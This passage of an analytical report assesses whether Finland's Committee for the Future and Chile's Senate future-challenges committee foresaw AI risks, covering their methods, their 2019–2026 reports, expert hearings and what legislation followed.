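# Parliamentary foresight committees and their record on anticipating AI risks

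## What parliamentary foresight bodies are and how to judge their record

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions now. It need not predict which one will happen. Companies, universities and international organisations took it up in the 1960s, and governments followed. Since the 1970s, a small number of legislatures have set up their own bodies for similar work. These are either technology assessment offices, whose analysts study the effects of new technology for the legislature, or committees for the future, whose elected members consider long-term questions rather than one ministry's business.

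Artificial intelligence falls within the remit of both. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2026), which has 183 member parliaments, lists AI in its 2027–2031 strategy among the changes that require parliaments to rethink how they carry out their mandates. Parliaments mostly respond to events, and the questions are whether their foresight bodies saw the risks of AI early and whether any law changed as a result.

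### Why legislatures tend to react

The usual explanation for political short-termism is the electoral term. A member who faces voters every four or five years gains little by preventing a harm that would have appeared in ten, because voters rarely credit politicians for harms that never occur. Koskimaa and Raunio (2023), in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, a worldwide comparison of future committees, call short electoral cycles the main cause of this short-termism.

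Even a far-sighted member has little say over what the chamber discusses. According to *LawMaking* (Saiegh, 2014), governments in parliamentary democracies usually propose at least 70 per cent of the legislative agenda and see roughly 80 per cent of their proposals adopted. Individual legislators introduce 27 per cent of the bills, and fewer than one in five of these become law. Under the rules of the UK Parliament, government business has precedence at every sitting of the House of Commons, with listed exceptions. In presidential systems, such as those of Chile and the United States, individual legislators introduce more than 72 per cent of bills but get only a fifth of them passed, against about 65 per cent for the executive's bills.

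Parliaments also depend on outsiders for knowledge. A single ministry drafts most laws, and one committee then takes the lead on each draft, so no ministry or committee is the obvious one to handle a subject that cuts across ministries, as AI does. Committees hear witnesses, but many of them represent organised interests with ample means to defend the status quo. New technology makes this imbalance worse. The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki points out that, in a technology's early stages, only the people close to its development may know what it could do. In AI, many of those people work for the companies that sell it.

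### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a legislature with plenty of time and expert staff would face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, society could steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his observation that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control is costly by then because people have arranged their businesses, jobs and daily routines around the technology.

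Collingridge proposed ways to deal with his dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work, including these remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. A legislature that follows this advice can act on poor information because it keeps its decisions easy to reverse.

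Foresight addresses the other half of the problem, the lack of knowledge. Its practitioners write scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures that readers can compare. They also practise horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of developments that may matter later. If the work goes well, it provides some of the missing knowledge while control is still easy.

The severity of the dilemma is disputed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, argues that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well since the 1970s. They did best where the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as with air pollutants; where engineers could build in precautions, as in aviation and nuclear power; and where the danger lay in the research itself. Regulation often lagged and then caught up, as it did with cars, millions of which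 were polluting the air before anyone cleaned them up. Catching up late counts as success only if the damage is still reversible.

The same article also describes the hard cases, including risks from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities. General-purpose AI, meaning AI that people can use for many tasks, including ones its developer did not plan for, fits that description very well. The article concludes that technology assessment has rarely informed collective decisions about risk in advance, and has often turned to easier questions or become a procedural routine.

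### The two families and their neighbours

The US Congress created the first technology assessment office in 1972, and European parliaments took up the idea in the 1980s. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which dates from 1990, traces the movement to legislators who wanted balanced and independent information on science. To become a full member of EPTA, a body must serve a parliament and have its own budget and secretariat. Some parliaments have a permanent committee, some have a unit within their administration, and others rely on an independent institute. According to the IPU (2025), the British office has a board of members from both houses and outside experts that meets quarterly to advise on research topics.

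Committees for the future came a generation later. Finland's parliament founded the first in 1993, and most others took it as their model. Koskimaa and Raunio counted eight such committees in 2023, plus two research centres attached to the parliaments of Estonia and South Korea. Aceituno counted at least 14 active bodies in *Parliamentary Committees for the Future* (2025). Part of the difference is definitional, since Aceituno includes the Scottish Parliament's futures forum and an informal all-party group in Britain, which Koskimaa and Raunio leave out.

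The two families overlap. Finland's committee also assesses technology and belongs to EPTA, while France's assessment office consists of deputies and senators. The practical difference is whether analysts or members do the thinking. Members seldom have a year to spend on a subject such as facial recognition, as an analyst can, but unlike analysts, they can table amendments. A committee's powers can't be inferred from its name. The IPU's *Proactive parliaments* (2025) describes a Lithuanian committee that reviews and proposes legislation and an Icelandic one that handles neither bills nor budgets.

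An ordinary committee works mainly on bills that the chamber refers to it, within one policy area, and its members follow their parties. A committee for the future relies much more on own-initiative work, which it chooses without a bill or a request. It works across the boundaries between ministries, looks decades ahead and produces long reports instead of decisions. Koskimaa and Raunio liken its culture to that of an academic seminar.

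British select committees fall somewhere in between. They examine a subject or a department and report on it, but don't decide on bills. They choose their own inquiries, though these mostly concern what the government is doing now. Some bodies are set up for a single subject. The House of Lords appoints special inquiry committees that must finish within a year, and Germany's parliament sets up inquiry commissions (Enquete commissions) in which outside experts sit alongside members of parliament. Such a body can do excellent work on AI, but after it dissolves, nobody has the job of asking ministers what became of its advice.

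Unlike parliamentary bodies, foresight units inside governments sit close to the officials who draft laws but depend on the government of the day. An interviewee in Koskimaa and Raunio's *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking* (2024) said that Sweden's efforts had been short-lived because incoming governments usually stopped their predecessors' projects.

The parliamentary bodies that last tend to have little power. Israel and Hungary each gave a commissioner for future generations the means to delay legislation, and both commissioners antagonised members. Israel appointed no successor after 2006, and Hungary folded the post into a weaker office in 2012. Koskimaa and Raunio's 2023 comparison concludes from this that less influential committees survive longer. With ten surviving bodies and three defunct ones, the pattern is only suggestive, and Argentina's commission lasted only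 a few months in 2019 even though its role was merely consultative.

### From report to law

Many reports go no further than publication. In Britain the government is supposed to reply to a committee's report, usually within 60 days according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees* page, but this limit is a convention with no penalty. In June 2026 a member of the Women and Equalities Committee complained in the Commons that a reply on cosmetic procedures was two months overdue. The Deputy Speaker answered that she had no power to compel one (Hansard, *Point of Order*, 2026).

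In its reply, a government may accept, reject or merely note a recommendation. A study by the Constitution Unit, a London research centre, and Commons staff examined seven select committees from 1997 to 2010. According to the Nuffield Foundation's summary, governments accepted about 40 per cent of recommendations, and a similar proportion took effect. Small requests succeeded more often than large ones, although about a third of calls for significant change did succeed. A committee can raise its acceptance rate by asking for little, so the rate alone is a poor measure of merit.

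If the recommendation needs a new statute, someone must introduce a bill, which is more likely to pass if a minister introduces it, according to Saiegh's figures. In most democracies the bill then goes to a committee, which reports it back to the full chamber for debate and a vote. Where there are two chambers, the second repeats these steps and both must agree on one text. In a parliamentary system the head of state's assent is a formality. In a presidential system the president can usually veto the bill, and the legislature then typically needs a two-thirds majority to override the veto. Bills rarely fail because a chamber votes them down. More often a committee never reports the bill or the chamber never finds time for it, and in many countries unfinished bills lapse at the end of the session or the term.

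An amendment is a faster way for a foresight report to influence the law. When a government bill on the subject is already moving, a member can propose changing a single clause, and the report can supply the argument or even the wording. The report should therefore come out before the vote as well as before the harm. If a warning appears a month after a law passes, the next revision may be years away.

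### Four questions for every case

Bodies with such different powers need a common test, and four questions supply one.

1. Did the body name the risk?
2. With what lead time did it do so?
3. How specific was the warning?
4. What action followed that documents can show?

To count as naming an AI risk, a text must connect AI with some harm, so listing AI as a megatrend is not enough. If a body's reports don't mention a risk, that also counts as part of its record.

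Lead time is the time between a body's first specific warning of a risk and the moment when the risk became a general political concern. That moment is hard to fix, so this report uses 30 November 2022, the date OpenAI released ChatGPT, for all cases. The release brought generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, to the wider public. The date suits some risks better than others. The European Commission had already proposed a law on AI in April 2021, with much attention to automated decisions about people, so a committee that first warned of such decisions in early 2022 would count as early by this measure even though the risk was already a political concern.

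The third question is how specific the warning was. Vague warnings are easy to issue early, so lead time means little without specificity. A committee that writes every year that AI raises ethical concerns will eventually look prophetic. A specific warning identifies who could be harmed, through what mechanism, and preferably which law would have to change.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. In EPTA's 2017 *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the German office notes that proposed legislation never quotes its sources of information, and the European Parliament's panel says it seldom does. So the offices rely on indirect signs, such as praise from members, places on committee agendas, press coverage and demand for studies. In one round, German members suggested close to 70 topics, and the office could take up 12. These signs show that members value the work, but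 they are self-reported, and none shows that the work changed a law.

Stronger evidence of a committee's influence would be a government reply that accepts a recommendation, an amendment in the committee's own wording, or a minister's speech that cites the report. A resemblance between a report and a later law doesn't settle whether the report had influence, because the ministry may have consulted the same experts. This strict test misses some real effects, such as changes in what members talk about, that don't show up in legislation. Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, measured how much Finnish members talked about the future in plenary debates before, during and after their service on the committee. Committee members spoke roughly one more future-focused sentence in every three hundred than other members did, a small but statistically significant effect.

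### Five kinds of AI risk

"AI risk" covers dangers with little in common, and a body may be early on one and blind to another. Five kinds recur.

- Unfair or opaque decisions and surveillance. Software that sorts job applicants or benefit claims may treat groups unequally or give no reasons, and face recognition lets the police or a company follow people at scale.
- Loss of work. AI may take over tasks faster than people find new ones, or push down the pay for those that remain.
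- Manipulation of information. Fabricated text, images and voices can deceive voters or customers and make genuine evidence easier to deny.
- Misuse for cyber or biological attack. A model may help someone to break into computer systems or to make a dangerous pathogen.
- Loss of human control. AI systems may pursue goals that their operators did not intend, in ways that people can no longer correct or stop.

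Some of these risks were easier to foresee than others. Unfair decisions and surveillance were visible in systems already in use before 2022, and discrimination and data protection law gave legislators a starting point. The effects on work and public information depend heavily on how employers, voters and governments respond, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts among the features that make a risk hard to manage. Misuse for attack and loss of control chiefly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and developers discover some of what these models can do only by testing them. Naming loss of control shows little foresight, since Alan Turing raised it in a talk in 1951. It would have been much harder for a committee to describe, before 2022, how it might come about and what a legislature could require of developers.

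## Finland's Committee for the Future

Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession, to respond to a government report on the country's long-term prospects. It made the committee permanent in 2000. The committee has 17 members from across the parties and chooses most of its subjects itself. Sixteen people from eight parties took part in approving its latest large report, in April 2026, and none attached a dissent.

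The committee's fixed duty is a dialogue with the government, which sends parliament a two-part Report on the Future once each electoral term. Part one describes how the world is changing and sets out scenarios, and part two proposes measures on a single theme. The committee hears experts, collects opinions from other committees and drafts a position for the whole chamber to adopt. In 2025 the government submitted part one of its current report, with four scenarios for 2045: a world of cooperation, a world of technology giants, a world of blocs and a world that is breaking apart. The committee (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta in Finnish) replied in *Valtioneuvoston tulevaisuusselonteon ensimmäinen osa Strateginen toimintaympäristöanalyysi sekä skenaarioita vuoteen 2045* (TuVM 1/2026).

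The committee does not normally examine bills, but it can offer an opinion on them. In its 2024 opinion on a government proposal, HE 109/2024, it suggested that Finland consider a law to ensure that decisions take account of the welfare of future generations.

Since 2012 the committee has done much of its technology assessment with a scoring method of its own, the Radical Technology Inquirer.

### How the Radical Technology Inquirer works

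Ville Vähämäki, a Finns Party member who led the committee's work on radical technologies, objected that published rankings of coming technologies rarely explained their criteria and mixed laboratory ideas with products close to sale. He wanted a method for ranking technologies by open rules, and the committee commissioned three foresight researchers to develop it. Their Finnish report came out in 2013. *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, 2015) presented the method in English with updated entries.

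The researchers gathered ideas through a Facebook group, where about 600 people registered and about 100 suggested sources. They then chose 100 technologies themselves. Each technology had to be on the market in some form by 2020, have a good chance of vast worldwide use by 2030 and rest on principles already published in the peer-reviewed literature. Most entries are clusters of related techniques, such as self-driving cars or cheap biosensors.

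Next the researchers defined 20 areas of social need, which they called global value-producing networks. These include passenger transport, retail, learning, health care, national defence, and democracy and social cohesion. For each area they described how Finns meet the need today, how new technology could meet it by 2030, what the change would save, which laws stand in the way and what threats might follow. This arrangement shows when one technology matters in several areas, which a ministry looking only at its own field could easily miss.

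Evaluators then gave every technology 25 scores, one for its impact on each of the 20 areas and five for how ready it was and how well Finland could exploit it.

| What the evaluators marked | Range | What earned the top mark |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on each of 20 areas | 0–20 | The area's expected development depends on the technology |
| Maturity | 1–4 | A version is on sale in a growing market |
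| Scientific interest | 0–2 | Researchers are doing a vast amount of work on it |
| Independent development | 0–1 | Companies, public bodies or hobbyists are widely developing products |
| Finnish know-how | 0–1 | Finland has significant research or development skills |
| Finnish access to customers | 0–3 | Finnish firms hold a strong position across the whole potential market |

The middle impact marks corresponded to sums of money. A technology earned 3 in an area if it could add tens of millions of euros in Finland, 5 for more than a hundred million and 10 for more than a billion. A large enough effect on people's everyday lives could also earn these marks.

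To turn the marks into a ranking, the evaluators added up the 20 impact marks, added up the other five with maturity counting twice, and multiplied the two totals:

score = (sum of impact marks) × (2 × maturity + scientific interest + independent development + Finnish know-how + Finnish access)

The 25 technologies with the highest scores received four stars, the next 25 three stars, and so on. The researchers set both Finnish marks to zero for a separate global ranking.

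Two entries from the English edition show how this works. "Open data and big data" was already on a growing market, so it scored 4 for maturity, which counts as 8. With 1 for independent development and nothing for scientific interest, its multiplier on the global list was 9. "Automatic speech recognition and translation" also scored 4 for maturity. Linturi and colleagues called it scientifically interesting, which is worth at least 1, and gave it nothing for independent development, so its multiplier was 9 or 10. The gap between the two therefore came from impact. The researchers listed effects of open and big data in all 20 areas and of speech technology in 14. If every affected area earned a 3, open and big data would score 60 × 9 = 540 and speech technology 42 × 9 = 378. In the global ranking they came 2nd and 29th. Once the Finnish marks were included, open and big data rose to 1st and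 speech technology fell to 34th.

Outsiders can see exactly why a technology ranks where it does, but they can't tell whether an impact mark of 3 should have been a 5. The three researchers and the committee's adviser, Olli Hietanen, agreed on 2,000 of the marks in face-to-face sessions, and Linturi and Kuusi filled in the other 500. They described the marks as ad hoc judgments and the weights as intuitive, and they invited others to try different weights.

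The formula also favours familiar technologies. Because maturity counts twice and multiplies everything else, a technology on sale today has a large advantage over one that exists only in the laboratory. Linturi and colleagues acknowledged that their highest-ranked technologies tended to be well known already, and they urged readers to watch the uncertain, low-ranked ones. One example they gave was the slowing of human ageing, which ranked 55th although it could change people's lives enormously.

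A more serious limitation for anticipating risk is that every impact mark counts value added, in money or in daily life, and the formula subtracts nothing for harm. A technology that both enriches and endangers people scores as well as one that only enriches them. The ranking measures opportunities, as the original Finnish title, *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta* ("Finland's hundred new opportunities"), suggests. Warnings appear only in the accompanying text, so a member who reads just the list will miss them.

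### What the earlier editions foresaw about AI

The committee described its own record on AI in TuVM 1/2026. Open and big data ranked first among the hundred technologies in 2013, and neural networks and deep learning had reached the top by 2018. The committee's reports first used the term "artificial intelligence" in 2016, and a 2022 publication described the whole AI field just before generative AI reached consumers.

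In the English edition, open and big data came first only in the ranking that included Finnish strengths. Extremely dense processors came first in the global ranking. The researchers expected these to keep improving for at least a decade, to about a hundred times the transistor density of the day. In hindsight both were good choices, since large neural networks needed huge amounts of data and computing power. But neither entry was specifically about AI, and none of the hundred entries was a language model or a program that writes text. Machine learning and language processing appear as methods for handling big data. Pattern recognition came 25th in the global ranking, and prediction from self-organising data came 66th.

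Speech recognition and translation was the closest entry to a language model. Linturi and colleagues reported that teams at Skype and Microsoft had used neural networks to cut speech recognition errors by more than 30 per cent. They thought that by 2030 people might be able to chat online in their own languages, at least if they spoke a major one. That forecast came true years early, but it concerned machines that translate people's messages and gave members no reason to expect machines that write messages themselves.

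Some of that edition's warnings were specific. The researchers noted that Finnish law restricted the use of driverless cars on streets and motorways. They advised legislators to place liability on whoever was best able to prevent accidents, and predicted that traffic and its harms would grow if society did not prepare. On automated logistics, they foresaw fewer jobs for professional drivers and insisted that no single chain of events should be able to damage society's central functions: "Only local risks are acceptable." These passages identify the people affected, the mechanism and in one case the law, at least seven years before the November 2022 cut-off. However, they concern machines that move people and goods, while the AI that became a political concern in 2022 mostly handled words and images.

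Face recognition is a more ambiguous case. The researchers expected that by 2030 many people would carry a phone-like device able to identify a person from a photograph, and they listed its uses as social networks, security, entertainment, trade and personal services. A reader worried about surveillance could have inferred the risk from this forecast, but the forecast did not warn of it.

The 2016 publication was a short follow-up on how the technologies had developed since 2013. The committee used the term "artificial intelligence" in it, six years before ChatGPT. Under the test in the previous section, that counts as identifying the technology but not yet as naming a risk.

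The researchers rebuilt the method for the next full edition. *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a 2022 journal article by Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues, describes the new version, which has a firmer basis in theory and relies on systematically collected scientific and technological news. Each of the 20 areas now had two competing "regimes", the established way of meeting a need and a challenger that new technology might make possible. In passenger transport, for instance, the private car with a driver competes with a service of autonomous vehicles. The researchers also redefined the technologies around the technical bottleneck that each might remove, and completely redesigned the evaluation. The rise of neural networks between 2013 and 2018 therefore reflects the new method as well as changes in the world, and rankings in the two lists are not strictly comparable.

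The 2018 edition came closer to legislation than its predecessor. In his preface to Linturi and Kuusi (2018), *Societal transformation 2018–2037*, Vähämäki called it "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies". He said the team had dropped its questions about export customers and instead consulted trade unions, ministries and research institutes. The team set out to identify 100 new professions, found 200, and looked for 100 legislative objectives "with which the adoption of technologies can be streamlined". Such a list is useful to a parliament. Good safety rules can also speed adoption, by giving people reason to trust a product, but a list drawn up for this purpose is more likely to include laws that block a new service than gaps in the law that leave its users unprotected.

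Four years before ChatGPT, the committee had neural networks at the top of its list and a process for turning technologies into legislative aims, but it was slow to follow up. Vähämäki had written in the first edition that the list would certainly be wrong within a year and needed continuous updating. The full editions came out in 2013, 2018 and 2026, and generative AI arrived midway between the last two. According to *Radical Technology Inquirer*, EPTA's page on the project's history, the reports that applied the method in 2020 and 2021 dealt with genetic engineering, the Covid-19 pandemic and sustainable development.

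The 2022 publication, *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* ("AI solutions today and in the future"), fell within that gap. Looking back in 2026, the committee said the publication had already shown how AI affects life beyond the digital world once people connect it to other technologies, citing driverless vehicles and preventive health care. Both had been among the committee's themes since 2013. The committee did not claim to have predicted chatbots. The survey appeared in the same year as ChatGPT, so it came months ahead at best, and there is little evidence here that it prepared members for what ChatGPT brought.

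The committee reportedly questioned a language model at a hearing in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, so members may have had more direct experience with the technology than the committee's publications suggest. If this happened, it had little lasting effect, since the committee's 2026 account of its AI record omits it.

### The 2026 edition and its use of generative AI

In 2024 the committee launched a pilot in which generative AI, which it had been studying, helped to assess the social effects of a single technology, humanoid robots. The report predicted that robots able to hold conversations and learn by themselves would begin to spread beyond manufacturing within five to ten years. During the pilot the models became good enough to search systematically for new technologies as well, so the team used them for most steps of the full method.

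Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) wrote *Societal transformations 2026* to update the picture of coming technologies and to find out how much of a whole foresight exercise AI can do under explicit constraints. They kept the 100 technologies and 20 areas and sorted the technologies into 12 groups. According to the committee, the three technologies that will most change how people create value over the next 20 years are worldwide broadband, AI systems in which many agents cooperate, and trustworthy AI systems. An agent is an AI system that can act with some independence.

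The third choice treats reliability as a technology that someone still has to develop. It also shows how the method's bias towards opportunity can favour safety. The formula doesn't score danger, but safer AI can rank higher if it is worth money.

The report's summary is 90 pages long, and more than 2,000 pages of appendices contain the results, including the evidence for each technology, the assessed impacts and the scoring criteria. Björkroth and colleagues designed the appendices chiefly for AI systems to read and published them as a data package with instructions. Linturi also built a version of ChatGPT that answers questions about them. Anyone with a free account can use it, though the team cautions that the quality of the answers depends on the model.

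This means four people no longer have to assign 2,500 marks using their own judgment, and the next update need not take eight years, but it also makes the work harder to check. In 2013 a sceptical member could ask Linturi why a technology had earned a 5. Now the reasons are in an appendix that few members will read unaided, and a chatbot that explains them may get them wrong. Experts had told the committee that same spring that language models cite their sources inaccurately and that AI may produce research faster than people can verify it. As a safeguard, the team included source references and scoring rules in the appendices, so a determined reader can trace a claim to its origin. A parliament would be wise to check a sample of the entries this way before relying on the rest.

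### What experts told the committee in 2026

The committee chose AI as one of seven themes for its second round of hearings on the government's Report on the Future. It asked how AI might influence people's thinking, what would follow from the spread of autonomous agents, and what would happen to young people looking for work.

Influence operations received the most attention. Experts told the committee that deepfakes take less and less skill and money to make, and that a flood of empty machine-made content buries useful information. They also described "large behavioural models", which simulate how groups will react so that a campaign can test and automate its messages. An operator can combine such a model with a language model and a person's digital footprint to tailor content to that person's existing beliefs, which makes the manipulation hard to notice. The committee heard that even short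 conversations with a chatbot can lead voters to switch candidates, especially if the bot is polite. It also heard that Russian and Chinese actors may already have fed large amounts of slanted material to the models people use.

The experts' warnings extended beyond elections to customer service bots. Nothing technical prevents a company from making such a bot persuasive, and customers who grow attached to it are easier to persuade, which blurs the line between advertising and manipulation. They also saw defensive uses, such as detecting campaigns early and mapping the networks behind them. Their most concrete legal suggestion was to label AI-made content clearly, which they considered an effective way to meet the transparency duties in the EU AI Act.

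The experts first considered agents in ordinary public services. One conversational service could guide people to the right office and fill in their applications, so they wouldn't have to learn how the administration works. Its safety depends on how much independence, memory, access rights and control over other systems the developer gives the agent. The experts said that the manufacturer of the AI system, the company that builds it into a service, or the user could be liable for an agent's decisions, but they didn't settle which. The 2015 edition had proposed that liability for harm caused by driverless cars should fall on whoever can best prevent it, and the same principle could have been applied to agents.

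In one expert's scenario for 2035, AI has become a long production chain running from data and cloud services to coding agents and the systems of companies and public authorities. If a few suppliers dominate that chain, one faulty update could disrupt dozens or hundreds of processes in several sectors at once. The expert called this a monoculture risk and recommended investing in society's general ability to recover as well as in the security of individual systems. The warning resembles the earlier one about automated logistics. It is one of the more useful points in the hearings because a legislature can act on it through procurement and emergency planning without knowing which model will be best in 2035.

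The same scenario included systems that improve themselves. Coding agents would write, test and develop working software, partly without direct human control, leading to a race between self-improving systems that provide services and others that attack them. This is the closest the committee came to discussing the loss of human control. The expert was mainly uncertain about whether the transition would be orderly or would leave some players behind for good, which is a question about competitiveness. There was no discussion of how people would stop or correct such a system, or of the use of AI to make biological weapons.

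The evidence on young people's jobs was mixed. In the United States, early-career employment had fallen by 16 per cent in occupations exposed to AI. The expert had found no such effect in Finland or Denmark, and suggested that Finnish firms may be slower to adopt the technology. The longer-term worry is that if AI does the routine work through which beginners learn their trades, they will not gain the experience needed to check what it produces. The expert recommended teaching students to evaluate and direct AI, creating new forms of workplace learning and offering short retraining courses that people can take while working. The committee also discussed a possible repeat of "Engels' pause", the period in early industrial Britain when wages lagged behind productivity and social unrest grew.

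The committee was less careful in its conclusions than its expert had been. It wrote that AI was taking the easy routine jobs in the United States and that people feared the same in Finland, but left out the finding that no such effect had appeared in Finland. Members who read only the conclusions would get a stronger impression of AI's effect on Finnish jobs than the evidence supports.

None of these warnings is early by the November 2022 cut-off. By the time the committee approved the report on 22 April 2026, almost three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, deepfakes and persuasive chatbots were familiar subjects. The common cut-off is less fair to the warnings about agents and supplier concentration. Public authorities were only beginning to build the systems those warnings describe, so Finnish legislators still had time to act on them.

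### Scenarios without probabilities

Most experts praised the government's report as systematic and of high quality. Their main complaint was that it gave no probabilities for the four scenarios or the developments behind them. It also did not separate likely or inevitable changes from unlikely ones that would have a huge effect. They argued that these omissions make it hard for decision-makers to set priorities.

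The complaint bears directly on AI because one of the government's four scenarios is a world of technology giants, and it matters whether officials consider that outcome the most probable or a remote one. The experts also felt that the report should have integrated radical technological change more fully into its overall picture. The report listed surprising developments, such as the break-up of Russia, an ice age in Europe and the end of the World Wide Web, as "wild cards", but did not explain how they would alter the scenarios or the policy choices.

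The government has a reasonable case for not assigning probabilities to its scenarios. It presents them as possible paths, not forecasts, and none will come true exactly as written. A probability for an entire world in 2045 would be close to guesswork, and a figure such as 30 per cent might make it look more reliable than it was. This reasoning is weaker for narrower developments, because experts can roughly estimate how likely a given type of AI system is to be in wide use by 2030 and later check whether they were right. The Committee for the Future agreed with the critics and wrote that more systematic estimates would make the report more useful, but it left this request out of the resolution it put to the chamber.

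### What became of the AI evidence

That resolution lists eight things that parliament should require of the government. The third, on AI, asks the government to prepare better for the challenges that AI creates, and for tolerating uncertainty and continuous crises in general. The fifth asks it to secure Finland's competitiveness in skills and in the use of new technology. None of the eight mentions liability for agents, the labelling of AI-made content, persuasive customer service bots or dependence on a few suppliers. The hearings had produced specific warnings, but the committee turned them into a request so general that a government could claim to have met it by doing very little.

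In the eighth point, the committee asks the government to promote a "generational responsibility act" to strengthen the rights of future generations. It had raised the idea in its 2024 opinion, and experts at the 2026 hearings also supported stronger legal protection. The committee made no comparably specific proposal on AI. One likely reason is that the EU makes much of the law on AI, which leaves a national committee with fewer statutes to ask for.

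The chamber sent HE 46/2025, the Finnish bill that implements the EU AI Act, to the economic committee and asked three other committees for opinions, but not the Committee for the Future. That committee took its own evidence on AI in spring 2026, after the government had introduced the bill. The economic committee, in turn, did not comment on the government's Report on the Future, although seven of the sixteen committees that had the chance did.

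An opinion on HE 46/2025 might have changed little, because EU legislators had already settled the main rules and a national bill could only fill in the rest. A Finnish committee that wants to influence European law has to speak earlier, while the European Commission is still preparing its proposals. The Grand Committee, which handles EU affairs in the Eduskunta, similarly wanted parliament and government to discuss major EU initiatives earlier and to use foresight more systematically in those discussions, according to its opinion on the Report on the Future. For AI, early involvement looks more promising than commenting on implementing bills.

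The committee's clearest successes are in how the government plans for the future. In 2022 parliament adopted a resolution, drafted by the committee, that required better links between foresight and decisions and an assessment of how new laws affect later generations. The government followed parliament's resolutions when it prepared its next report, which all the ministries worked on together, and experts who spoke to the committee confirmed this. This meets the strict test of a recommendation with a documented result, but the result is procedural and doesn't show how the government will deal with any particular technology.

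The procedure itself has weak points. Several ministries told the committee that their foresight does not systematically inform budgets or resource allocation, and that it gives way to other work when senior managers do not insist on it. The part of the report that proposes measures also arrives near the end of the electoral term. The committee now wants to reverse the order, with the broad analysis ready about a year before an election, so that parties and the next government can use it, and the proposals early in the new term, while there is time to carry them out.

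### The effect on members

Defenders of the committee would say that laws are the wrong measure of its success, because the Eduskunta created it to inform members, not to legislate. Koskimaa and Raunio's comparison of such committees to an academic seminar supports this reading, since a seminar succeeds if participants leave with better questions, even if no law results.

Hanretty and Koskimaa's study of plenary speeches tests that defence. Its before-and-after design separates the effect of serving on the committee from the possibility that future-minded people seek it out. At the rate they found, a member whose speeches are 20 sentences long would add one future-focused sentence every 15 speeches. The measure counts any talk about the future, so it cannot show whether members became better informed about AI, and it misses what they say in party meetings and closed committee sessions.

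Those unrecorded settings may matter more than the plenary. Finnish members usually sit on more than one committee, so a member who hears an expert explain supplier concentration in one may raise it while working on a bill in another. If that happened with HE 46/2025, the Committee for the Future influenced the law without an opinion or a vote, and no document would show it.

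## Chile's Senate committee on future challenges

The Chilean Senate's Committee on Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation (Comisión de Desafíos del Futuro, Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación) convenes experts and publishes documents about the long term. Finland's committee studied AI while other committees worked on the AI bill, but the Chilean committee also reviews legislation. The Senate refers bills to it, and its five members vote on them before the full chamber does. In April 2026 a list of pending bills from Senado de Chile (2026) included one on technology transfer that had already been through the committee twice. In October the committee received a proposal to stop children under 14 from opening social media accounts without their parents' consent, according to the Senado de Chile's *Presentan moción para regular plataformas digitales y proteger a menores de edad*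 (2026).

The committee owes much to Guido Girardi, a physician and centre-left senator who became its chair. In 2011, as president of the Senate, he launched Congreso Futuro, an annual event where scientists and philosophers from Chile and abroad give public talks. The committee took shape at about the same time. Researchers who came for the event met senators who could set up a working group or draft a bill. By 2019 the committee had, in effect, a small technology assessment office. Its Council for the Future (Consejo del Futuro) had its own staff and a permanent group of academic advisers, and the committee could also call on researchers at the Library of Congress.

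### The 2019 call for an AI strategy

The committee's work on AI began when its members wanted to hear about advances in research. In March 2019 it formed a technical group under José Rodríguez, a professor at Universidad Andrés Bello who had won Chile's national prize for applied science. Most of the group's dozen members were computer scientists or engineers, but it also included a neuroscientist and a philosopher. With support from library researchers, the group compared the AI strategies of eight countries, then discussed its draft at two larger meetings. The copper workers' federation took part in the second, which was about jobs.

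The result was the Senado de Chile's *Inteligencia artificial para Chile* (2019), published that September under the names of Girardi and the committee's other four senators. The group described six challenges:

1. AI will replace workers, at different speeds in different sectors, so the state needs to plan retraining.
2. Organisations can use AI to make decisions about people, including decisions those people could make for themselves.
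3. Training data carries the biases of past human decisions, so algorithms applied to a whole population may discriminate.
4. AI works best with easy access to data, which conflicts with privacy.
5. As devices and services come to depend on AI, people may no longer understand how they work.
6. A few companies may control the data that everyone else generates, and such monopolies need democratic control.

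The warnings came 38 months before the November 2022 cut-off and 19 months before the European Commission proposed its AI law. They are fairly specific about mechanisms, and the third explains how discrimination arises and who suffers it. They are much vaguer about remedies. The group called for "regulations" on data and transparency but did not name a Chilean statute that needed to change. It was summarising the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted a few months earlier, which already covered transparency, accountability and human intervention, rather than reporting risks it had discovered itself. The committee's achievement was to bring an international discussion into a national legislature early.

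None of the six challenges concerns fabricated text and images, cyber or biological attacks, or AI that people can no longer control. The second challenge comes closest to loss of control, but there the group was concerned with the rights of the people affected.

Some of its most useful observations were about Chile. When companies or public agencies automated a service, they tended to leave users to work out the new system themselves. Chile's system for evaluating research also held AI research back, because evaluators favoured journals, while AI researchers publish mainly at leading conferences, where they get an answer in months.

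The group wanted a national strategy, run by a formal government body, rather than a bill. It also proposed an online public consultation, with six weeks for the public to respond and two weeks to analyse the answers with the help of AI. At the end, the government would have a list of key actions with estimated budgets.

Participants at the second meeting wanted a detailed employment survey to find out who held the jobs that would disappear. The committee later helped set up an expert group on the subject, and the brief from Mesa Trabajo del Futuro (2025) presents contrasting scenarios for 2050. In the scenario where Chile carries on as before, it adapts late and piecemeal, and automation continues to displace occupations. The brief gave legislators a more developed picture than the 2019 document had, but it came well after generative AI had reached Chilean workplaces.

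### How much the 2021 policy owed to the committee

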